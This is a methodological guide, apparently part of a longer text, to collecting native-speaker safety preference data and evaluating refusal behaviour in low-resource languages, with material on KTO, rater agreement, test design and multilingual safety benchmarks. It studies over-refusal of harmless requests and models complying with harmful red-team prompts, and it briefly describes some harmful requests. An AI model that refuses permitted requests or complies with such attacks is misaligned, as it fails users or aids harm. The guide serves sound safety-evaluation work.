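People rarely type in standard dictionary spelling. Many Twi speakers, for example, type "3" and ")" for the letters ɛ and ɔ. Hausa is written in both Latin and Arabic script. If reviewers standardize the spelling and script, the model won't train on the kind of text that users will send it.

The simplest policy is to keep each prompt as the writer typed it and store any standardised version in a separate column. Reviewers should reject prompts that nobody would say, but they shouldn't reject a prompt for its spelling. The form should record each prompt's dialect and script, and the team should set a minimum number of prompts for each dialect and script it wants to cover. Without these minimums, the dialect of the university's city will probably dominate.

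Judges also need a rule for prompts that mix languages, so they know, for example, whether an answer entirely in English is acceptable when the prompt is partly in Swahili and partly in English. One workable rule is that the answer should use the language and script that make up most of the prompt, with ordinary borrowed words allowed. Setting a rule before judging starts matters more than which rule is chosen, because judges who make up their own will appear to disagree about harm when they really disagree about language.

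### Three ways to record a judgement

| Format | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two answers | Which one is better | Both may be unacceptable |
| Rating, such as 1 to 100 | How good each answer is | People use the scale differently |
| Good/bad label | Whether one answer is acceptable | It cannot rank two acceptable answers |

Choosing between two answers is the usual format. Ganguli and colleagues used it partly because seeing two answers each time gave workers twice as many chances to catch the model behaving badly.

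Kirk and colleagues chose ratings for PRISM. Participants moved a slider on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and never saw the numerical score, to keep them from anchoring on it. Researchers can turn ratings into a ranking but not a ranking into ratings, and ratings also show how strongly someone prefers an answer. Kirk and colleagues concede that sliders take more mental effort and that one person's 70 may not mean the same as another's.

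For a small team, the best compromise is probably to have judges pick the better of two answers and then label each one good or bad. They have already read both, so the labels take only a few extra seconds. "Should an assistant give this answer to this person?" is a better question for the label than "Is this answer harmful?" because it covers both harmful answers and harmless but bad ones, such as a refusal to help with a birthday invitation.

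### Training on good/bad labels

DPO's loss compares two answers, so it cannot use a single labelled answer, but Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) can. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) names the method after the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In KTO, the reference point is how far training has moved the model overall.

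Let $r = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$, the same log-ratio as in DPO, and let $z$ be the model's average drift from the reference copy. The loss for one answer is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z))] & \text{if the label is good} \\ \lambda_U\,[1 - \sigma(\beta(z - r))] & \text{if the label is bad} \end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much good and bad examples count. Computing $z$ exactly would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it. They pair each prompt with an answer to a different prompt in the same batch, average the log-ratios, and set the result to zero if it is negative.

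Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, both weights are 1 and $z$ is 1. A good answer with a log-ratio of +2 has a loss of $1 - \sigma(0.1)$, or about 0.475, compared with 0.5 at the start of training. A bad answer with a log-ratio of −1 has a loss of about 0.45. But if the model's general drift also reaches 2, so that $z$ is 2, the loss on the good answer returns to 0.5. To lower that loss, the model therefore has to raise the good answer's log-ratio by more than it drifts in general.

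KTO suits a small pool of raters because each rater reads one answer instead of two, which halves the reading and the exposure to disturbing text. Refusals that native speakers have already checked can also go straight into training. So can harmless prompts with a single good answer, as in the Singlish experiments.

The labels don't have to be balanced either. Ethayarajh and colleagues threw away 90% of the good examples when training Llama 7B, and KTO still did better than DPO. They recommend weighting good examples by $\lambda_D$ and bad ones by $\lambda_U$ so that $\lambda_D n_D$ is between 1 and 1.5 times $\lambda_U n_U$, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of good and bad examples. With 600 good answers and 200 bad ones, a team could leave $\lambda_D$ at 1 and set $\lambda_U$ between 2 and 3. Ethayarajh and colleagues add that a higher weight on bad examples may work better for preventing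 toxic output.

In another test, they kept only one answer per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%. The KTO model won 63.1% of comparisons with reference answers, against 60.0% for a DPO model trained on full pairs. That difference is within the margin of error, so KTO did about as well with much less data. The experiments used GPT-4 to judge general answer quality and did not test refusals in a low-resource language.

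DPO may still be the better choice when the judgements are clean and consistent. KTO gives little weight to examples that the model finds very hard, which protects it from wrong labels but can also stop it learning from hard examples that are labelled correctly. When raters contradict each other, KTO with equal weights favours the majority, and Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that this conflicts with many theories of fairness. If seven raters approve of a joke and the three who belong to the group it mocks do not, training will make the model more likely to tell it, so the team has to settle such cases beforehand.

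### Giving judges answers that differ

No format helps much if all the answers are alike. If a model produces two nearly identical refusals, the judge's choice between them provides almost no information about which refusals people want.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured this problem with everyday requests. They sampled four answers at a time from each of 21 models and checked which values the answers expressed. On average, only 15% of the sets contained an answer that leaned towards tradition or religion. Asking one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" in a single response raised the figure to 60%.

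The difference also appeared in training, when the researchers tried to steer models towards a particular set of values. Models fine-tuned on ordinary samples barely beat chance, even when the samples came from 21 models. Models fine-tuned on the deliberately varied answers won roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons with the originals. An LLM judge both chose the preferred answers and scored the results, so the experiment shows what models could learn from the data, but not which answers people would prefer.

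Nobody in this study judged refusals, but the same method should work for them. For a question about hiding an unwanted pregnancy, a model could write a flat refusal, a refusal that names a local clinic, general health information, and an answer that preaches. A native speaker's choice among these four would be useful. The team should generate the answers in its own language if the model writes it well enough, because the language can also change the values the answers express. All 21 models leaned towards secular values and self-expression in English, but some moved towards traditional values in Hindi.

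### When raters disagree

Raw agreement between two raters flatters them, because they would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If two raters agree on 80% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction matters most when nearly all items get the same label. For example, the 79.7% agreement between GPT-4 and the native speakers in the Aya project gives a kappa of only about 0.44.

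Agreement about harm tends to be low even within one country. Ganguli and colleagues had each attack's author and three reviewers rate its success on a five-point scale, and the multi-rater kappa was 0.32. Reducing the ratings to yes or no raised it to 0.49, which is another argument for simple labels. Ning and colleagues report 0.77 on a related measure for their four severity levels. Their annotators revised labels that language models had proposed, which may have nudged them towards the same answer, although labels from people alone closely matched the model-assisted ones in a check of 500 items.

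A low kappa doesn't show why raters disagree. For example, an answer might tell a woman whose husband hits her to speak to his family before going to the police. One rater marks it bad because the delay could put her in danger, and another marks it good because the family is the only authority the husband respects. This is a real difference in judgment. If the second rater marked it good because they missed the sentence about the violence, the disagreement would come from an error, but the recorded ratings would be the same.

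The easiest way to tell careless mistakes from real disagreements is to ask the raters. Each rater writes a one-line reason, rereads the item without seeing the other's verdict, and either changes the label or keeps it. This usually clears up careless mistakes. If both raters keep their labels, the team should check whether they understood the question in the same way, since one may have judged the advice and the other its tone. If so, the instructions need fixing. Patterns across many items are also worth checking. If women mark a certain kind of answer bad far more often than men do, retraining the raters neither will nor should remove the gap.

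A third judge helps when one of the first two has made an error, but when they really differ, the result depends on who happens to be third. In that case, the team has better options. It can look for a new answer that both sides accept, such as one that gives the police number and also suggests a trusted relative. It can set a policy that the people at risk make the final decision on certain subjects. Or it can leave the item out of training and keep it as a test case. In every case, it should store each individual label, because the majority verdict alone doesn't show whether anyone disagreed.

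### Differences between countries and within them

How many raters a team needs, and how varied they should be, depends on where people's preferences differ. PRISM suggests that region matters somewhat. Participants in Africa ranked Mistral 7B seven places higher than participants overall did, and those in Asia ranked LLaMA 7B seven places lower. But PRISM also found that rankings from random samples of 100 people were very noisy, so some of these differences may be due to chance. People in different regions also talked about different topics, which affects how well a model does.

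Zhang and colleagues used the same set of questions to survey 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests in a local language and chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had picked to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country but differed little between countries on the values tested.

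This is good evidence against treating one Brazilian as representative of Brazil. It is weaker evidence that countries agree about harm, because the requests were for things like travel tips and help with writing, and professional translators had translated them all from English into the local languages. Requests written separately in each country might well have shown more disagreement between countries. Neither study can separate the effect of language from that of country, because PRISM was entirely in English and the survey varied language and country together.

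Zhang and colleagues' later dataset, Community Alignment, is a more useful model for collection. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, 66% of them in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, so a researcher can see how opinion splits on a single question. The judges explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. A small team could copy the design by having everyone judge the same 30 or so prompts and dividing up the rest.

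PRISM also shows the risks of a narrow panel. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting small groups of Americans choose one model for everybody. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that people liked less, and when only white participants chose, non-white participants were worse off on average. Even the most popular model was the favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others, so some disagreement will remain however well a team recruits.

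### Do recorded preferences exist before the question?

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that raters often have no preferences to report, contrary to what this section has assumed so far. Decades of survey research show that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that they form opinions on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. If preference data contains many such answers, a model trained on it will learn quirks of the questionnaire.

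Some raters contradicted themselves. One PRISM participant gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In the PluriHarms dataset, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, one rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and ignore its alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request to raise the reactor's power by changing boron levels and suppressing the automatic shutdown. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100.

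The best reply is that one person's inconsistency matters less once a team combines several people's judgements. The paper's figures support this for two of the three pairs of prompts, where the average rating moved by 0.0 and 1.1 points. The average for the reactor pair fell from 79.6 to 64.7, but one researcher decided which prompts matched, and these two are arguably not equivalent, since the second could sound like a question about efficiency. A 100-point scale also produces swings that a simpler question would hide. Someone who rates an answer 60 one day and 80 the next would probably call it good both times.

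Some of the headline numbers also look weaker on inspection. Ghafouri and colleagues found 136 inconsistent pairs of ratings in PRISM, but the person had rated the same answer twice in only 65 of them. In the other 71, the answers differed, so giving them different scores was not inconsistent. They also write that removing the least consistent PluriHarms raters shifts average ratings by 13 points, but 13.2 points is the gap between the more and less consistent halves. Dropping one half would shift the overall average by about half as much. They report that filtering flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In an appendix, they count 17 flips when only the more consistent half votes and 11 when only the other half does. If the 18.6% adds these together, filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the verdict on about 11% of prompts.

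Under the consistency measure behind those results, raters qualify as consistent if they give similar scores to all prompts on one theme, such as self-harm. But a careful rater should rate a request for help avoiding self-harm as far less harmful than a request for methods. Filtering by this measure could remove the people who read most closely and keep those who react to the topic. This selection might also explain why the "consistent" raters found more harm overall.

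The reply has limits for a low-resource language. Averages stabilize with 90 raters, but a Twi project may have two per item. Averaging also doesn't help when a prompt's wording biases all the raters in the same direction. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a weak or context-dependent preference can still be worth training on, and that nobody has yet shown that filtering by their tests produces a better model. They therefore make a stronger case for testing the raters than for discarding the data.

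They propose tests at three levels of cost:

| Extra cost | What to do |
|---|---|
| 5–10% | Show each rater some items twice, with at least 20 others in between |
| 15–25% | Also write a second wording of 10–15% of the items and compare the ratings |
| 50% or more | Also repeat 20–30% of the items after a week or two, vary the order, compare groups of raters and interview some of them |

The cheapest level needs more repeats in a small project. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, but they also say a reliable estimate needs at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In the plan for 900 prompts, each of 18 people makes about 100 judgements, so 8% would be only about eight repeats. Fifteen repeats each would add 270 judgements, or about $270 in pay, which is a small cost for a reliable estimate. Showing the two answers in the opposite order the second time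 also reveals who always picks the one on the left.

### Catching bad data during collection

Most faults in the data are much easier to fix in the first week than after collection ends. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues trained every participant, included attention tests and had people audit the written explanations. The table adds checks for the most likely failures in a language project.

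| Failure | How to detect it |
|---|---|
| Text pasted from a chatbot | Give several chatbots the same brief and compare the results; look for long texts that appear all at once |
| Literal translation from English | Ask another speaker whether anyone would say this; search English datasets for the writer's English version |
| One template used repeatedly | Blank out the names and nouns, then look for matching sentences |
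| Approving every refusal | Include refusals of obviously harmless requests |
| Not reading the answers | Include answers that only repeat the prompt |

It is hard to measure how often writers use chatbots. Kirk and colleagues discouraged PRISM's participants from submitting text written by a language model, but a team that only asks won't know how many people complied. A team should estimate the rate in its own pilot, for example by having a few writers work during a call and comparing those prompts with the ones they write on their own. Chatbots often refuse to write harmful requests, so writers may use them more for the harmless twins, the English translations and the written reasons. Software for detecting machine-written text is unlikely to be reliable in a language with little text to train it on.

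Some of Ganguli and colleagues' workers reused a template, repeatedly asking for an insulting term for some group that starts with some letter and changing only the group and the letter. They were paid per set of five conversations, so this let them earn more. Hourly pay removes most of that incentive. An automatic warning, like the one in the Amplify app, is kinder to writers than rejecting 40 similar prompts afterwards. For LinguaSafe, Ning and colleagues grouped texts by meaning to remove near-copies, but software for this may work badly in Hausa or Twi, so it is worth running the check on the English translations as well.

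Raters who approve every refusal are easy to miss because they look careful. Refusal is the right response to most harmful prompts, so such a rater may agree with colleagues 90% of the time on those. The habit is easier to see on the harmless twins. If a rater has approved 18 of 20 refusals of harmless requests, the team should ask why. The rater may have taken "safe" to mean "says no". In that case, the instructions are at fault, and the team needs to recheck the earlier labels.

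Raters are sometimes inattentive even in well-run projects. One PRISM participant gave 91 out of 100 to an answer that only repeated the prompt. A single slip like that means little, so a team should look for several before it acts.

None of these signs proves bad faith. Someone may paste in a long text because they wrote it in another app that has a keyboard for the language. An older speaker may normally write sentences that seem stiff. When a language has only a few dozen available writers, a false accusation can harm a project more than a bad prompt, so someone who speaks the language should talk to the contributor before rejecting any work.

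## Checking whether the data made the model safer

The attack success rate can fall after training without the model becoming safer. The test prompts may have been too similar to the training prompts, or the model may now refuse almost everything. It may also write such poor Hausa that nobody could use its answers, harmful or not. A team can rule out most of these explanations by designing the test before training.

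### Setting the test prompts aside

The test should use native-written prompts that the model has not seen, even as variants, ideally from people who wrote none of the training data. For example, a team with 600 native-written harmful prompts should set aside 300 for the test, then use a model to generate variants of only the rest. If the team instead generated ten versions of all 600 and drew 300 test prompts at random from the resulting 6,000, nearly every test prompt would have variants in the training data. Prompts about the same scam should all go in either the training set or the test set, even if different people wrote them.

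*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) splits its data for ten African languages by scenario, so no test scenario appears in the training data. Each scenario has up to two harmful and two harmless prompts.

The *IndoSafety* results (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) are harder to interpret. The researchers wrote 321 prompts about Indonesian subjects, and a model wrote about 720 more based on those. The researchers then added translated English prompts, set aside 500 of the total for testing and trained on the other 2,014. They balanced the split by category of harm but do not mention keeping related prompts on the same side of it.

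After this training, Sailor2 8B, a Southeast Asian model, gave 35 unsafe answers to the 500 formal Indonesian prompts, down from 201. Unsafe answers also fell from 196 to 45 in Javanese and from 178 to 45 in Sundanese, although the training data was all in formal Indonesian. Similar prompts in the training and test sets could explain part of the drop in Indonesian, though probably not all of such a large drop. The Javanese and Sundanese prompts were translations of the same 500, so they have the same problem. Azmi and colleagues also did not test for over-refusal.

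A team that reruns the same test after every change will gradually select models that happen to do well on that test's prompts, so it should hold back perhaps 100 other prompts until the final check before release.

### Harmless twins and readable answers

Each harmful test prompt needs a harmless counterpart that is also in the test set, and a second native speaker should check the counterpart, as with the training prompts.

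A useful measure is the number of pairs in which the model gets both prompts right, declining the harmful one and helping with its harmless twin. A model that refuses everything scores zero, as does one that answers everything. This number can't be calculated from the refusal rate on harmful prompts and the help rate on harmless ones. A model that declines 285 of 300 harmful prompts and helps with 255 of their 300 twins could have handled anywhere from 240 to 255 pairs correctly.

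Someone also has to check that each answer is in the user's language and makes sense. In RefusEU, the small model trained only on English answered in the prompt's language less than half the time. Azime and colleagues call a related failure "incidental non-assistance", where a model gives no harmful help only because its answer is broken or incomplete. They used an LLM to score the language quality of answers from 0 to 100. Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.1 on the English versions of the prompts but only 8.4 on the African-language versions. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 99.0 and 86.2.

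Software can do some of this checking. Azmi and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify the language of each answer, and it was right in 97 of the 100 cases they inspected. Detecting refusals is harder. An existing multilingual refusal detector had an F1 score below 70 on African-language answers, while one that Azime and colleagues trained on their own data scored above 90. A team without a detector that works well in the language should have people label the refusals.

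### Checking the judge

An LLM judge can label every answer, but native speakers need to check a sample of its labels. That sample must include answers the judge called safe, since GPT-4 missed about half of the harmful answers in the Aya project.

Suppose the judge labels 30 of 300 answers harmful and 270 safe. Native speakers read all 30 and a random 90 of the others. They agree that 24 of the 30 are harmful, and they find six harmful answers among the 90. Each of those six stands for three answers, because the raters read a third of that group. The estimated total is 24 + 18 = 42, or 14% instead of the judge's 10%. This estimate is rough because the 18 depends on only six answers, but it is better than using the judge's 10% uncorrected.

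The raters should see answers from before and after training in random order, without knowing which model wrote them or how the judge labeled them. The team also has to count the answers that the judge did not label. When Azime and colleagues tested different judges, some blocked the harmful material they were supposed to assess. Leaving those answers out could remove the worst ones from the results.

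### How many test prompts are enough

If 30 of 300 independent prompts draw a harmful answer, the measured attack success rate is 10%. The usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{300}} \approx 0.034$$

where $p$ is the measured rate and $n$ is the number of prompts. The true rate is therefore probably between 6.6% and 13.4%. Halving the margin would take 1,200 prompts.

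The formula doesn't work when a model has no failures, because it gives a margin of zero. Instead, we can calculate the highest true rate of harmful answers that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of 300 safe answers is $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%. A model with no failures in 300 prompts could therefore still give a harmful answer to one request in a hundred. If a single type of harm has only 20 test prompts, the true rate could be as high as about 14% despite a perfect score.

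The formula is also unreliable for small tests. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the theorem with fewer than a few hundred items. For one failure in 60 prompts, the formula gives a range of −1.6% to 4.9%, although a failure rate cannot be negative. The Wilson interval, which most statistics packages can calculate, gives 0.3% to 8.9%.

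All of these calculations treat the prompts as independent, which variants of one seed are not. If a model helps with one version of a *jeonse* scam, it will probably help with the other four, so those four add little information. A common approximation for the number of independent prompts that a test is worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of variants per seed, and $\rho$ measures how similar the results are within a seed, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 60 seeds, five variants of each and a $\rho$ of 0.5, the 300 prompts give as much information as 100 independent prompts, and the margin of error on a 10% rate grows from 3.4 to 5.9 percentage points. If $\rho$ is 1, they give as much information as 60, and the margin is 7.6 points.

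Sampling several answers to the same prompt creates the same problem. *evalci* (2026), a paper about a software library for comparing models, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that standard errors can more than triple when the calculation accounts for such grouping. Tripling the standard error reduces precision as much as cutting the number of independent prompts to one ninth. Translating a test into more languages doesn't add independent prompts either, so the 2,500 test prompts in IndoSafety are 500 prompts in five language varieties. The simplest solution is to average the results for each seed and treat each average as one data point.

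Comparing a model before and after training is easier, because both versions can answer the same prompts. Suppose harmful answers fall from 45 to 30 out of 300, or from 15% to 10%. If the two results came from separate sets of prompts, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5.3 points, so the improvement could be chance. If both came from the same 300 prompts, the team can count how many answers changed. Suppose 25 changed from harmful to safe and 10 from safe to harmful. If training had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which Azmi and colleagues used for their before-and-after results. The team should also read the ten answers that became harmful, which may reveal a new weakness.

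### What safety tuning costs in usefulness

Counting refusals misses cases where the model still helps with a harmless request but gives a vaguer or less complete answer than before. *Who Pays More for Safety?* measures this loss in six languages. The researchers compared four safety-tuned models with copies that lacked the refusal behaviour because the refusal direction was edited out of their weights. Both versions answered the same 300 borderline but harmless prompts in each language, machine-translated for languages other than English. GPT-5-mini then judged which answer was more helpful, comparing each pair twice with the order reversed the second time.

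The safety cost in a language $L$ is the rate at which the copy without safety tuning wins:

$$\text{Cost}_L = P(\text{untuned answer preferred to tuned answer} \mid L)$$

At 50%, the judge has no overall preference. The researchers were mainly interested in how far each language's cost was above or below English's.

| Model | Cost in English | Average cost in the other five languages | Difference in points |
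|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | 39.4% | +10.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 |

The downside of safety tuning was greater than in English in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and non-English language. In nine of those 13, tuning also removed fewer unsafe answers than it did in English. The researchers call this a double penalty and say it affects the majority of non-English languages, but nine of 20 is not a majority. In some of the nine, the difference in unsafe answers removed was also very small. For Gemma, tuning reduced the unsafe rate by 78.4 points in English and by 76.2 to 77.5 points in the four languages with a double penalty, a difference of at most seven prompts out of 315.

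Refusals explain much of the loss in helpfulness on the hardest set of harmless prompts. The tuned Gemma model refused 22 of 100 prompts in English and 53 of 100 in Vietnamese, while its untuned copy refused none in either language. Refusals explain much less of the loss on the two easier sets, where the judge usually preferred the answer with more practical detail or wider coverage when both versions helped.

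The main doubt is whether the edit that produced the untuned copies also damaged them. The Gemma and Qwen2.5 copies lost more comparisons than they won in every language, which is odd if the edit only removed unnecessary caution, and Gemma's average score on general tasks fell from 66.0 to 62.2. If the edit did more damage in some languages than others, that could be mistaken for a difference in safety cost.

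As a check, the researchers repeated the comparison with ordinary requests unrelated to safety. Gemma's gap between English and the other languages shrank from 19.3 points to 6.2, and Qwen2.5's gap disappeared. About a third of Gemma's original gap may therefore have nothing to do with safety, but that still leaves most of it.

They also trained two versions of Qwen3 8B that differed only in whether 20,000 of the training examples were English safety data or ordinary instructions. The effect was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in four other languages. The larger Qwen3 model showed the same pattern, which somewhat supports the method. But Gemma and Qwen2.5 showed the opposite pattern, so this result does not confirm the main finding.

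The researchers attribute the lower cost of Qwen3 32B outside English to a safety mechanism that fails to engage in other languages. Their figures give little support for this, since the model gave unsafe answers to between 3.5% and 10.2% of harmful prompts in those languages, compared with 6.7% in English.

The judge's reliability is also in doubt. One native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese checked about 100 comparisons, with a kappa of around 0.64, but nobody checked the judge in Vietnamese, Arabic or Thai. Answer length also affected the results. When the researchers kept only pairs of similar length, the gap fell to 13.3 points for Gemma and 8.0 for Qwen2.5.

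A team that does its own safety tuning can avoid the problem with the baseline by training a second copy of the model with ordinary examples in place of the safety data. Native speakers can then judge which model answers the harmless twins more helpfully. With 100 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, small enough to detect a gap like Gemma's.

### Why safety can fade after later training

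A model that passes the test may fail it after someone trains it further, even on harmless data. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They translated 1,000 machine-written examples unrelated to safety into eight languages (Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog), then fine-tuned six small models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on one language at a time. Including repeat runs and different settings, the study covers 357 models.

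The test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests. Native speakers reviewed the translated requests and rewrote them where necessary. The table shows how often three of the models complied before and after one pass through the training data.

| Model | Training language | Compliance in English | Compliance in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | Same as English |
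| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | Same as English |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | Same as English |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
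| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

The effect depended on the model as much as on the language. Every training language except Irish made Gemma 3 1B far more compliant. Qwen3 0.6B became less compliant in most languages, but it also responded to fewer harmless requests, so it probably got worse in general rather than safer.

Testing only in English can miss a loss of safety in the language used for training. After training on Portuguese, Gemma 3 4B complied with about four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Yet training this model on languages other than English generally made it less compliant with harmful requests in English.

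The fading happens partly because training changes some of the weights that refusals depend on, and harmless data doesn't reward the model for keeping its refusals. Hawkins and colleagues also measured how far training moved the internal difference between harmful and harmless prompts. English data moved it the most in five of the six models, yet the models trained on English often stayed closest to their original compliance rate. The size of an internal change is therefore a poor guide to a model's behavior.

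These figures probably overstate the risk for a large model with careful training. Hawkins and colleagues deliberately used strong training settings. Gentler settings changed Gemma 3 1B less, although its compliance in Hindi still rose from 16.6% to 43.3%. In a smaller check, Llama 3.1 8B became more compliant in English, while Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters became less compliant. Some of the increases outside English may also reflect better command of the language.

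When the team reruns its safety test after later training, it should test in English as well as in its own language. General benchmarks can't replace the safety test, because safety and general ability often did not change together.

### Locally written benchmarks

A public benchmark lets a team compare its model with others, but benchmarks described as "locally written" vary widely in how much local people wrote. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) covers seven Southeast Asian languages, and native speakers wrote one of its three parts. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started from prompts that 155 experts wrote for the Amplify Initiative, but used only English ones. For *TukaBench* (2026), people wrote new prompts in English, which the researchers then had translated and localised.

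| Benchmark | Languages | Who wrote the prompts | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndoSafety | Formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese, Minangkabau | Researchers and a model, plus edited translations from English | Assistants |
| SEA-SafeguardBench | Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tamil, Tagalog, Vietnamese | Native speakers for one part; translations and templates for the others | Guard models |
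| UbuntuGuard | Ten African languages | Experts for the English seeds; models for the conversations | Guard models |
| AfriGuard | Ten African languages | A model, with native speakers checking the prompts and translations | Assistants and guard models |
| *TukaBench* | Seven African languages | People, in English | Assistants |

IndoSafety is useful for comparing language varieties within one country. SahabatAI, an Indonesian model, gave unsafe answers to 13.6% of the formal Indonesian prompts and 34.8% of the same prompts in Sundanese.

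For the native-written part of SEA-SafeguardBench, people listed 1,338 cultural topics and wrote safe and unsafe prompts about them. These prompts were easier to classify than the translated ones, so native authorship evidently doesn't guarantee a hard test. On a scale where 100 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one, GPT-4o scored 98.1 on the native-written prompts in Southeast Asian languages and 92.3 on the translated general ones. Annotators disagreed more about cultural content, such as criticism of Thailand's royal family, and Tasawong and colleagues added a "sensitive" label for cases without a clear majority.

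UbuntuGuard tests whether a guard model can tell if the assistant in a conversation followed a given set of rules. GPT-5 wrote the rules, other models wrote the conversations, and Google Translate produced the African-language versions. Of the 15 models tested, 11 did better on African-language conversations when the rules stayed in English. gpt-oss-safeguard 120B had an F1 score of 81.5 with English rules and 52.0 with translated ones. Poor translation of the rules may be part of the reason, since only four volunteers checked samples, each in one language. For now, a team using a guard model should try English rules first.

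*TukaBench* used GPT-5.2 to remove new prompts that it easily refused. That makes the test harder, but a failure rate on the remaining prompts doesn't show how often a model would fail with ordinary users.

None of the three African benchmarks uses test prompts that people first wrote in an African language. The Amplify dataset contains such prompts, including some in Akan, the language group that includes Twi. But it is less suited to testing whether a model gives answers that help with crimes, so a team worried about fraud in Twi would still have to write its own test.
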